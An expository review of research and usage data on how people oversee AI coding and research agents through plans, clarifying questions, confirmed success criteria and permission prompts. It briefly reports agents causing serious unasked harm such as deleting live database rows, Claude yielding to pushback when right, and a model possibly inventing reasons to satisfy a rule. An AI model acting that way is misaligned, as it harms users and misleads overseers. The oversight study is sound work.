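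In a direct test, people would bring their own short requests, the agent would misread some of them on purpose, and researchers would count how many people notice from the plan. Other groups could answer a clarifying question or see a one-page draft instead of a plan. None of these experiments included such a test, so the value of *d* for misread goals is still unknown.

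## Asking users to confirm tests and success criteria

When confirming criteria, the product manager judges a description of the report itself, rather than predicting whether a list of steps will lead to the right report, as they must when approving a plan. *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) makes the same distinction for software, where a specification sets out behaviour and acceptance criteria but not how to build the program. Judging the intended result should make some faults easier to catch. In the currency task, for example, a user can say that both trades must go through without knowing the one-action rule. The user or a program can also check the finished work against the confirmed criteria.

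### Three criteria for one report

Suppose the agent guesses that the product manager wants commercial products, and proposes three criteria for the report:

1. It compares at least five systems on cost and features.
2. It cites a source for every claim.
3. Every system it recommends is a closed-source product.

A report could meet all three criteria by comparing five open-source frameworks and recommending none of them, because the third criterion applies only to frameworks the report recommends. Changing "recommends" to "covers" fixes this. The third criterion looks like exactly what the product manager wants, so to notice the problem they have to imagine a bad report that would still pass, which is harder than agreeing that each criterion sounds sensible.

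Experts miss such gaps too. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists share. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it.

A criterion can also be too vague to determine which option is better. In *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, Sharma and Suchdev (2026) had two research agents compare Microsoft and Alphabet, in some runs with "special attention to long-term growth potential". Six of the twelve reports from those runs ranked the companies on growth. Of these six, the four from an OpenAI model allowed for risk or predictability and put Microsoft first, while the two from an Anthropic model judged growth by its speed and put Alphabet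 first. Neither agent asked what the user meant by growth. This was a single comparison task, but it is an example of a choice that users could easily make themselves if the agent showed it to them. Sharma and Suchdev suggest showing users such choices before the research starts, but they didn't test this with users.

### How TiCoder chooses a test

The most detailed evidence on criteria confirmation comes from very small tasks, in which the user confirms tests for a single function. Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization*, introduced a system called TiCoder. In their example, a programmer wants a function that recognises "sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". The request doesn't say how many sequences. TiCoder works as follows:

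1. A language model writes many candidate programs and many candidate tests, each consisting of an input and an expected output.
2. TiCoder runs the tests on the programs and shows the user one test, such as whether the function should accept "aa_bb_cc".
3. The user answers yes, no or undefined.
4. After a yes, TiCoder discards the programs that fail the test. After a no, it discards those that pass. After "undefined", it discards nothing.
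5. It repeats this up to a set limit, then returns the approved tests and a ranked list of the remaining programs.

In the version tested by Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, TiCoder picks the test with the highest score, where

score = min(programs that pass, programs that fail) / max(programs that pass, programs that fail).

A score of 1 means an even split, so either answer removes half of the programs. Kobalczyk and colleagues' agent chose its questions on the same principle. The score doesn't measure whether the question makes sense to the user. In one problem, the top-ranked question was what a function should return for an empty list. Eight programs passed the test, 11 failed and 61 crashed, for a score of 0.73. But the reference solution also crashed on an empty list, so the right answer was "undefined" and asking the question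 achieved nothing.

### The gain from each question

Lahiri and colleagues tested TiCoder with Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, and a simulated user that answered from the reference solution. Asking one question raised the share of problems solved by 22 percentage points on one set of short Python problems and 25 on another. Asking five raised it by 38 and 54 points, respectively.

Fakhoury and colleagues repeated the experiment with more models. The table shows how often the top-ranked program was correct on HumanEval's 164 problems when the simulated user only accepted or rejected tests.

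| Model | No questions | 1 question | 2 questions | 5 questions | At least one of 100 programs correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 63% | 78% | 80% | 81% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 59% | 73% | 76% | 79% | 89% |
| code-davinci-002 | 30% | 52% | 63% | 74% | 91% |
| CodeGen-6B | 11% | 15% | 19% | 30% | 44% |

With GPT-4-turbo, the first question added 16 points and the next four added a total of 3. With code-davinci-002, a Codex model, the later questions together added slightly more than the first. TiCoder can only choose among programs the model has already written, so its score cannot exceed the one in the last column.

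All of these gains are upper limits for real users, since the simulated user never made a mistake. The first question's gain may also come partly from TiCoder's ranking, because the figures without questions are for a program picked at random. The paper's abstract gives an average gain of about 46 points after five questions, but the gains for individual models average about 34, even in the version where the user also corrects wrong outputs.

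In another comparison, GPT-4-32k solved 70% of the HumanEval problems when the researchers put all of a problem's tests into its prompt, and 76% with TiCoder and one answer from the user. This suggests that how a confirmed test is used matters. A model may not meet criteria it has been told, so something also has to check the result.

### Programmers judging tests

Fakhoury and colleagues then ran a study with 15 programmers, many of them PhD students. In each of three tasks, the programmers had to find the correct program among up to five candidates or say that none was correct. They did one task without tests, one after judging two proposed tests, and one after supplying the correct outputs for two inputs.

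| | No tests | Judged two tests | Supplied two outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Mental load (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |
| Time per task | 328 s | 284 s | 254 s |

Judging tests significantly improved accuracy, and both versions of TiCoder significantly reduced mental load. The other differences from working without tests could be due to chance. Part of the benefit came from having fewer programs to read, since correct answers about the tests left only three or four. The researchers also gave participants the goal and picked tests that would expose one or two of the faulty programs.

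One function had to find the smallest missing number in a list, counting from 0. Everyone who was shown a test with the list 1, 2, 4, 6 and the answer 0 correctly approved it, but when people had to supply the answer themselves, half of them wrote 3. Some of those who approved the 0 might also have approved a 3. On another task, though, both proposed tests were wrong, and everyone who judged them recognized this.

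If a user gives a wrong answer about a test, TiCoder discards every correct program, so mistakes do more damage here than in most clarifying exchanges. The researchers consider it essential that users can skip a test they aren't sure about.

### Larger tasks and drafted rubrics

Users find it harder to confirm tests when they can't read them or there are too many. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that unit tests may not suit the task or the user's expertise. The product manager could judge an example of a good comparison table but probably not a page of Python. Tests can also miss requirements that nobody stated. In *DevIntent* (2026), a pilot benchmark of 49 small programming problems, models wrote code that passed the stated tests but violated the developer's unstated intent.

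In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026) tried confirmation on somewhat larger tasks. Their tool, Aporia, asks yes-or-no questions about a design, such as whether to prevent authors from seeing who reviewed their paper. It keeps the answers in an editable list and writes tests for each answer. Fourteen programmers spent 25 minutes adding a feature to a conference website with Aporia, and another 25 minutes adding a different one with Claude Code running on the same model.

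Afterwards, participants described the rules the code followed, without looking at it. On average, 4.7% of the rules they described contradicted the code when they had used Aporia, compared with 12.1% when they had used Claude Code. Mental load didn't differ significantly, although they made about three times as many decisions with Aporia. After using Claude Code, one participant said they had not been "careful enough to approve the plan".

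This study doesn't show that the tests helped. Participants rated the list of decisions at 4.4 out of 5 and the questions at 4.1, but the tests at only 3.3. The accuracy measure also covers whether participants knew what their code did, not whether the code did what they wanted.

No one appears to have directly tested whether confirming criteria helps on long agent tasks. None of these studies compared agent tasks of an hour or more in which people confirmed criteria beforehand with ones in which they confirmed nothing. *Understanding Specification-Driven Code Generation with LLMs* (2026) sets out an experiment on how well developers can express what they want by refining tests, but it too is about code generation.

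For work that no program can check, the criteria usually take the form of a rubric. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), developers reviewed 50 rubrics that a model had drafted for judging bug fixes. They revised 44, though none needed a complete rewrite. In 31 cases they removed unnecessary requirements, and in 9 they corrected errors such as a wrong diagnosis of the bug. The most common fault would have caused some good work to fail, which is the opposite of the problem with the product manager's third criterion. The developers were preparing reference rubrics, so they had more reason to read closely than someone who just wants a report.

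People who used the research tool in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* had a similar complaint. Before it wrote a report, the tool proposed actions, such as adding a section on metrics, for them to accept or edit. When they disliked an action, the most common reason (44%) was that it was too narrow. In *iRULER* (2026), where people wrote their own rubrics, feedback with explanations improved the rubrics and had no significant effect on the time people took. A language model scored the rubrics.

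### Criteria that change once people see results

A more basic problem is that people may not know their criteria until they have something to judge. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that proposes criteria for a language model's outputs. The model was used to identify well-known people, companies and other entities in 100 tweets. Participants edited the proposed criteria and graded outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen used the grades to choose automatic checks.

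Eight of the nine were pleased with the proposed criteria, but at least five changed their minds as they graded. They wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of error, and they reinterpreted existing criteria. Two people at first rejected any output that included an entity that wasn't a proper noun, then decided to accept outputs in which most entities were proper nouns. Another had to work out whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet said "#Nike". "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said.

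People need criteria to grade outputs, but they discover those criteria partly by grading, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Two participants in their study found it useful to grade some outputs before choosing any criteria, but even people who graded first kept refining their criteria afterward.

This is a reason not to fix criteria at the start of a long task, when the user has seen no results. The product manager would be confirming criteria for a report they can only imagine, and the finished report could meet them all and still disappoint. Confirming criteria may also make people reluctant to change their minds. One participant twice marked an output as bad just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

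The study was small, and its participants were setting standards for a hundred short outputs, whereas the product manager wants one report. Someone whose criterion drifts from "all" to "most" may have understood the task better, or may have lowered the standard to what the model could manage. Writing criteria in advance offers some protection against lowering them in this way. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) tracked how people's ratings of a control idea changed between two rounds, to separate better results from changed standards.

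Having people choose the criteria improved the automatic checks in one of Shankar and colleagues' two comparisons. For product descriptions, EvalGen's checks caught 73% of the bad outputs, while a fully automatic method caught 49% with more than twice as many checks. For summaries of medical calls, both methods caught 33%. But the researchers chose the criteria themselves and also decided which outputs were bad, which probably favoured EvalGen.

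### Reopening confirmed criteria

Criteria drift is less of a problem if the user can revise confirmed criteria at set points. Sharma and Suchdev suggest that users revisit the criteria after reading the report, but by then a change may require redoing much of the work. Shankar and colleagues recommend that people refine criteria while they grade. A research agent could do something similar by giving the user a sample of its work to grade before it finishes.

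After reading a sample page, the product manager might realize that the report also had to explain how the systems work, and could add that requirement before the agent wrote the rest. A second review could take place after the agent has read the sources, when it is clearer what they can support. Gulati and colleagues' results suggest holding these reviews before much of the work depends on the old criteria. None of the studies compared fixed criteria with criteria that users could revise at scheduled reviews, so the best number of reviews is unknown.

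A brief look at real examples may be enough for some tasks. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), participants spot-checked items before they accepted a list of scoring criteria. One participant noticed that blood loss is more serious in children than in adults and added age to the list. Participants made few such additions and then treated the criteria as a settled basis for later adjustments.

Users can also fix some criteria from the start. One participant in Shankar and colleagues' study distinguished criteria that an output "must absolutely pass" from those it could occasionally fail. The product manager could make "closed-source only" a firm requirement before the research begins, and decide how much technical explanation they want after reading the sample page.

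## What usage records show about questions and approvals

Most people in these experiments worked on tasks that researchers had chosen. Usage records cover far more people doing their own work, but they show only what someone clicked, not how carefully they looked. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of code merges at a fintech startup, describes an engineer who checked an agent's findings before approving a change, but the platform recorded only the approval. Logs also usually can't show whether a question was useful, which *PersonaCUABench* (2026) and similar tests can check.

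Nearly all the public figures concern coding agents, and the largest sets come from Anthropic, which sells the product it was measuring.

### How often Claude Code stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined questions from Claude and interruptions by users in 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. The researchers could not read the sessions because of privacy rules, so Claude rated the complexity of each task and classified the questions and interruptions. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted more often on more complex tasks, but interruptions rose more slowly than questions.

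Many summaries of the study make a different comparison, that on the most complex tasks Claude asks more than twice as often as users interrupt. This comes from Anthropic's own list of findings, which Kostov reproduced in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*. The two comparisons can both be true. To use invented rates, Claude could ask in 4% of turns on the simplest tasks and 12% on the hardest, while users interrupt in 5% of turns on the hardest. Comparing simple and hard tasks gives better evidence about Claude's judgment, because the number of interruptions also depends on how closely users are watching.

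Independent records show a much lower rate of questions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code asked for clarification in 3.0–3.2% of turns, less often than users interrupted it (3.5–5.2%).

Different definitions of a question may explain part of the gap. Baumann and colleagues appear to count uses of the AskUserQuestion tool, which would miss questions Claude typed at the end of an ordinary reply. Their rates also average over easy and hard tasks. The developers are early adopters, and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool. The data still supports the idea that how often agents ask depends on the kind of work, since they asked in 6.8% of turns that involved writing code and 2.7% of turns that involved explaining or testing it.

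The February rates may overstate current rates. When auto mode was a research preview, Anthropic stated in its documentation that the mode nudges Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions. Auto mode is now the default for most users. The question rate in *SWE-chat* stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026, but only the last few weeks of that period came after auto mode became the default.

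### Why it stops

Anthropic also had Claude group the reasons for stopping. The last column sorts them by the kind of step involved.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | Clarifying question or informal plan approval |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Request for facts about the work |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Clarifying question |
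| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | Request for access |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | Permission or plan approval |

Only 13% of these stops clearly concerned an underspecified task. A choice of approaches may reveal what the user wants, as when the product manager picks a comparison over a survey, or it may be purely technical. The agent was therefore checking the goal in between 13% and 48% of these stops.

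Users' reasons for interrupting suggest that Claude also could have asked more questions. The most common reason, at 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. A question might have prevented some of those interruptions, but not the ones where the user had already explained everything and Claude still got it wrong. Only 5% of interruptions were to change the requirements.

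Users more often object after Claude has finished. Baumann and colleagues found that users pushed back on what the agent had just done in about 46% of prompts. Many of these prompts report bugs, which no opening question would have caught. The 46% figure is also approximate, because a small language model labeled the prompts and agreed with human labels on only 79% of a test sample.

Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as plan mode may affect how often it asks. Unnecessary questions were common in *PersonaCUABench*, a test of computer-using agents with simulated users. Of the 609 questions the agents asked, 53% were about something the request had already stated, and 24% were about something the user had left out.

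### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

In the same February study, new users let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they stop approving every action and instead watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the same four-point rise, saying that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

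The rise has other possible explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, and the default settings at the time pushed new users towards approving each action, as Anthropic acknowledges. The most experienced users may also have been unusual from the start. The analysis covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day.

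### What a 97% approval rate can mean

When Anthropic announced auto mode as the default in August, it reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave a figure of 93%. Anthropic took the high rate as a sign that many users approve prompts reflexively, though it acknowledged that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

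The approval rate can't separate these two explanations. Let *h* be the share of prompts that a user should refuse, *d* the share of those that they do refuse, and *f* the share of harmless prompts that they refuse anyway. Then

refusal rate = *h* · *d* + (1 − *h*) · *f*.

A 97% approval rate can result whether a user catches every prompt that deserves refusal or misses them all. If 3% of prompts deserve refusal, a perfectly careful user approves the other 97%. If only one in a thousand does, a user who misses every one will still approve about 97% of prompts if they turn down 3% of harmless commands, perhaps because they would rather do something else first.

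Users had also chosen which prompts to keep seeing. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed. The people who still saw prompts may have been more careful than other users, or just new to Claude Code.

### The study of paid testers

Estimating *d* requires showing people a command they should refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 professional testers, whom it paid through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured.

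Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't state whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point. If it didn't, the fall may instead reflect that the testers who got through 50 prompts were those who clicked faster.

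Even so, 13.6% is so low that these problems would have to be severe to reverse the conclusion. Simon Willison, a programmer who had predicted a security disaster involving coding agents in 2026, agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. He wanted more independent confirmation, though, of Anthropic's claims about malicious instructions hidden in files and web pages. An average can also hide the people who review carefully. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action manually.

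### Harm in sessions already under suspicion

Anthropic also reported serious unintended harm in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The company looked only at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had already flagged for review, from accounts that had opted in to sharing their data, so these are not rates for ordinary use. A model graded each session, counting harm if it was about as bad as deleting rows from a live database and the user hadn't explicitly asked for the action.

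The figures could differ this much even if both modes were equally safe. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of them seriously harmful, and the safety system flagged all 63. If it flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total, 6.3% of those would be seriously harmful. If it flagged 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because its threshold for flagging them was lower, the share would be 2.4%.

Users also chose their own mode, which further complicates the comparison. People may prefer manual approval when they work on live systems, where a mistake does more damage. The result doesn't show that approving commands causes harm, and it doesn't cover approval of plans. Anthropic published it, along with the 97% figure and the tester study, to justify a change to its product. It would have had less reason to publish figures that favoured manual review.

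### How often users reject plans

According to the August announcement, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. Anthropic included the comparison to show how little attention users give permission prompts, but it is also good evidence that users don't approve plans automatically.

Fatigue may help explain the difference, since a user may see dozens of permission prompts in a session but only one or two plans. A plan also covers decisions that people tend to keep for themselves. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and found that users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as done, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. The percentages are approximate because a model attributed the decisions, but the gap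 is large.

The independent logs show a similar pattern. Baumann and colleagues found that presenting a plan was the agent's last step in 14.7% of interrupted turns, although it made up only 0.1% of all tool calls. If users interrupted 4.5% of the 229,000 turns, 14.7% of those interruptions is roughly 1,500, or about half of the 2,966 plans in the data. The true share is probably lower, because the 4.5% is for Claude Code alone and some interrupted turns had no tool calls, so it is compatible with 39%.

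A user can reject a plan without finding a fault in it. In the plan dialog that Anthropic documents, users either approve a plan or keep planning and send feedback, so someone who likes a plan but wants one more test added may count as rejecting it. If users reject 39% of plans and always ask for another, they eventually approve one after seeing an average of 1.6 plans.

Like the 97%, the 39% rejection rate doesn't show what share of wrong plans users catch. If 40% of plans are wrong, as in the product manager's example, users could be catching almost every wrong plan and rejecting no good ones, or catching none and rejecting 65% of the good ones. Neither extreme is likely, but participants in He and colleagues' study trusted flawed and sound plans about equally, so we can't assume that the rejected plans were mostly the wrong ones. Many of the people who saw these plans had also chosen plan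 mode, so they were probably more willing to read a plan than the average user.

An older set of records from Atlassian, a software company, seems to show engineers approving plans much more readily. Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues (2024), in *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents*, followed engineers as they used an agent called HULA on their own tasks. HULA wrote plans for 527 tasks, and the engineers approved plans for 433 of them, or 82%. The other 18% includes tasks where the engineer stopped using the tool at that point.

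This is consistent with Anthropic's figure because Atlassian counted tasks, and its engineers could edit or regenerate a plan before approving it. If users accept 61% of plans and try once more after a rejection, 85% of tasks end with an approved plan.

An engineer's approval of a plan at Atlassian was only a weak sign that they thought it was good. In a survey of 109 engineers who had used HULA, only 41% agreed that the planned changes accurately matched the task. Of the 433 tasks with approved plans, 56 (13%) led to code that the engineers merged. Much of the drop from approval to merging was probably due to the coding models of 2024 rather than the plans, and an engineer may sensibly approve a doubtful plan just to see what code it produces. This wastes little time when the code takes minutes to write and nobody has to use it, but approving a poor plan for a long research report wastes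 more.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues don't report how often engineers edited a plan before approving it, and no vendor appears to publish that figure. GitHub's *Copilot metrics now includes plan mode* (2026) announced that business customers could track how much their staff use plan mode, but it gives no acceptance rate. Neither acceptance nor edit rates seem to be public for deep research agents, even though Gemini shows every user of its app a plan with an edit button. Edit rates would be more informative than approval rates, because someone who edits a plan has almost certainly read at least the part they changed.

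## What developers report about reviewing plans

Developers' own accounts give some detail that usage records lack, such as what a developer noticed in a rejected plan and whether rejecting it saved any work. The accounts are poor evidence of how often review succeeds, because people who write about their workflow tend to feel strongly about it, and several of the interview and survey studies sought out keen users. They are more useful for learning how review goes wrong and what a person has to know to correct a plan.

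### Three developers who stopped relying on finished plans

In *Claude CodeのPlan modeをやめてみる* ("Trying to do without Claude Code's plan mode"), Takeuchi (竹内, 2026), an engineer at the Japanese company FIXER, describes approving long, convincing plans from Claude Opus 4.7 without much thought. The plans followed no common standard, so the approach changed from one feature to the next. Claude carried out each plan faithfully, and the codebase ended up with duplicate functions and two ways of passing data around the interface. Someone who read every plan closely could still have missed the problem, because each plan looked reasonable on its own but was inconsistent with the others.

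Takeuchi replaced plan mode with grill-me for an app that tracks personal subscriptions. Grill-me is a few lines of reusable instructions that tell Claude to interview the user about every part of a design, asking one question at a time and recommending an answer to each. The interview took about 20 questions and 40 minutes. Takeuchi saved the results as architecture decision records, short files that each state a choice and the reasons for it, and had Claude consult them in later work. The project ended up with eight records.

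Takeuchi wanted to add a "paused" status for subscriptions, such as a gym membership suspended for two months. Claude asked whether a paused subscription should count towards monthly spending, whether it should trigger reminders, and whether it should become active again automatically. Takeuchi decided against automatic reactivation because users might think they were being charged again. Takeuchi believes that with plan mode, the discussion would have ended at the instruction to add the status.

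When reviewing a plan, Leth tended to fix the details and leave the agent's basic design unchanged. In one app, Claude proposed storing the user's list of categories in the settings. Leth asked what would happen with two devices. The settings didn't sync between devices, so the categories had to move into the app's main data model. Nothing in the proposal had looked wrong, and Leth thought of the question only because of past experience with apps that sync.

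In another of Leth's examples, Leth and Claude decided three times what should happen if someone reached the last screen without answering a required question, although the earlier screens made that impossible. Claude's tests passed every time because they created that situation artificially. A user who approved those tests as success criteria would also have approved the mistaken premise that the situation could occur.

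The most critical report is *Plan mode is dead* by Nadeem (2026), who had built a product around planning. The product, a desktop coding app called Nuanced, discussed a feature with the user, raised ambiguities, wrote a lasting specification and then built the feature from it. Early users had little interest in the specification, which was long and written by an AI, and Nadeem lost interest when reading it too. The company then added a Spec Tour to walk users through the important parts, but this only put more text on the screen.

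Nadeem concludes that plans used to both instruct the agent and help people understand what they were building. Better models are making plans obsolete as instructions, since these models can explore a codebase and make sensible assumptions. Helping people understand what they are building matters more than ever, but Nadeem thinks a plan is the wrong tool for it. People often learn what they want by building something, but Nuanced made them finish thinking before they started.

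This is one founder's explanation of why one product failed, and it may have failed instead because Nuanced's specifications were too long. The claim about instructions is also too broad. A better model can learn from the code how a project handles errors, but not that the product manager only cares about closed-source products.

### Developers who say that review saves rework

In *How I Use Claude Code*, by contrast, Tane (2026) never lets Claude write code until Tane has read and approved a written plan. Claude first writes a report on the relevant code, so that Tane can correct misunderstandings before Claude starts the plan. Claude then writes the plan in an ordinary file. Tane adds notes wherever something is wrong and Claude revises the plan, and they repeat this one to six times. Tane dislikes Claude Code's built-in plan mode and prefers a file that is easy to edit.

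In one note, Tane points out that privacy applies to a whole list, not to each item, so Claude has to restructure that part of the design. In others, Tane removes caching the project doesn't need and a retry mechanism that duplicates an existing one. Tane writes that without a plan, Claude typically makes a reasonable but wrong assumption, builds on it for 15 minutes, and leaves a chain of changes to undo.

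These corrections depend on knowing the product and its code. The participants in the study by He and colleagues, who caught few faults, had only a written request and a tutorial to go on. Tane also changes the basic design, which shows that an expert reviewer can go beyond the small repairs that worried Leth. But some mistakes remain even after six rounds, and Tane's examples of later corrections include a settings page that Claude built in the wrong app. The post dates from February 2026, and newer models may make fewer wrong assumptions.

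In *Stay in the Loop*, a developer describes agreeing on a plan, letting Claude work unattended, and going back to planning if the result is wrong instead of accepting quick fixes. In *No Vibes Allowed*, Horthy (2025) recommends explicit plans and human review for existing codebases, partly so that teams keep understanding their own code.

Interviews suggest that heavy users commonly put effort into planning with an agent to reduce later review and repair. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, the researchers' employer. Participants also found it hard to judge how much detail an agent needed, and some doubted at times whether writing it all out was worth the trouble.

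*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) observed 13 developers at work and surveyed 99 others. Eleven of the 13 controlled the design through plans, but eight of those wrote the plans themselves, and only two revised drafts from an agent. In the survey, 28 people said agents were good at following well-defined plans and 2 disagreed, while 13 favoured letting agents make high-level plans and 23 opposed it. Much of this enthusiasm for planning is therefore about plans that people wrote themselves, rather than agents' plans that they approved. The developers used 2025 models, and agents probably write better plans now.

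The developers in that study also gave the agent long plans in parts. Two had plans of about 70 steps, and neither let the agent carry out more than six steps at a time. They could still notice a mistake in step 40 while checking step 10, before the agent had acted on it.

Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed 19 developers and analysed 102 Reddit threads from May to August 2026. Developers again described planning heavily to avoid correcting the agent later, and one reported that a tight enough plan let the agent finish in a single pass. The researchers picked the threads with the most talk of supervision, so the threads probably over-represent people who plan carefully. Park and colleagues leave the question of whether more planning reduces later correction to future studies. The developers' belief that it does is plausible, but they could not see how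 the same task would have gone without the plan.

### Where developers put their attention

In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four engineers use Cline, a coding agent with separate planning and acting modes. Three went through the plan and the conversation behind it carefully, and one skimmed. Their attention then fell as Cline produced more text, and afterwards none could say how many functions the finished script had. The study shows little about ordinary habits because it had only four participants, a single task and an observer in the room. The engineers also saw only one plan, whereas Takeuchi's casual approvals came after many.

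Some of Dhanorkar and colleagues' participants also treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done, and checked it instead of the code. This saves a lot of time if the agent kept to the plan, but if it didn't, approving the plan makes the fault harder to find.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command, without looking closely. Somebody who clicks through permission prompts may therefore read plans or code carefully. Respondents also still stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task or chose an unsuitable approach.

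Developers seem to want to keep the decisions involved in confirming success criteria. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, asked 171 agent users who should do various parts of the work. Of these, 83% said the human should wholly or mainly decide what a task must achieve, and 73% said the same of deciding what counts as evidence that it works. Only 54% said so of developing and critiquing a specification or plan. Developers who want to make these decisions may still not make them carefully, and one respondent feared ending up in a job where "I just sign a contract where the machine says it works". The sample was mostly German and not representative.

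### Questions before a plan exists

Takeuchi and Leth both now put their effort in before the agent writes a plan. Leth tells the agent what matters most, then asks for several options and their trade-offs. Some of the Reddit developers use grill-me the way Takeuchi does.

This remedy has the most evidence, though much of it comes from simulated users. The closest test with people is Kasibatla and colleagues' study of Aporia. Programmers who used Aporia had fewer false beliefs about their code, but the study didn't show that the code was better.

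Takeuchi's interview took about two minutes per question. That is reasonable for an app Takeuchi will maintain, but the product manager probably wouldn't spend 40 minutes specifying a report that takes half an hour to produce. Takeuchi also warns that members of a team may answer differently and end up with conflicting records. Recommended answers are also easy to accept, so someone who approves a long plan without thinking could accept 20 of them the same way.

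Leth suggests asking twice whether a design could be simpler, because the agent's first reply usually defends its original proposal. But Leth also finds that Claude often gives in to pushback even when it was right, so a change of mind after the second question may only reflect the user's insistence. Leth addresses this with a standing rule that Claude can't reverse its position on pushback alone and must state what changed its mind. Leth offers no test of the rule, and a model could satisfy it by inventing a reason.

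### Marked assumptions and shorter plans

If reviewers can't tell an agent's considered choices from its arbitrary ones, the agent could label its assumptions and list the options it rejected. One respondent in Ververs and colleagues' study similarly wanted the agent to present its evidence, assumptions and "a small number of material decisions" at checkpoints. But *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) found that plan files in open-source projects mostly cover steps, file locations and tests. It found none that clarified requirements or explored designs, though few developers publish their plans.

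Tests of this idea have been discouraging so far. People did not clearly get better at catching errors when Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed them an agent's assumptions, or when Ghosh and colleagues gave them an exercise in finding assumptions. An agent also can't label an assumption it hasn't identified, and Claude probably didn't identify a single device as an assumption.

A plan could instead contain only the decisions that would be hard to reverse. This would suit Nadeem's users and spare the product manager a list of search steps, but nobody here has tested it. The agent would have to know which decisions matter, and that can be difficult. Storing categories in the settings looked routine, so a short plan might have left it out, yet it would have been hard to change after people had saved their data on several devices. A longer plan at least gives an experienced reader the chance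 to notice such decisions.

### Reviewing a first result

Nadeem's account suggests that it helps to build something early and react to it. One participant in Park and colleagues' study revises plans until satisfied with them, but still finds that a plan compresses some of what they want and fills other parts with guesses that become visible only in the result.

In He and colleagues' currency task, people were better at judging the outcome than the plan, which gives this some support. But reviewing results also takes effort. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that people who reviewed an agent's changes file by file understood the code better than people who accepted them automatically, but less well than people who had worked with a chatbot. Those who reviewed file by file may have been more careful people to begin with.

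Software suits this approach because developers can usually discard a bad attempt. When Claude goes in the wrong direction, Tane throws the changes away and starts again with a narrower request, which has worked better for Tane than repairing them. Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy, and over half of the answers called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. A bad first result wastes only the time spent making and reading it if the developer can undo everything, but a developer whose agent is about to change a live database needs to see at least that step beforehand.
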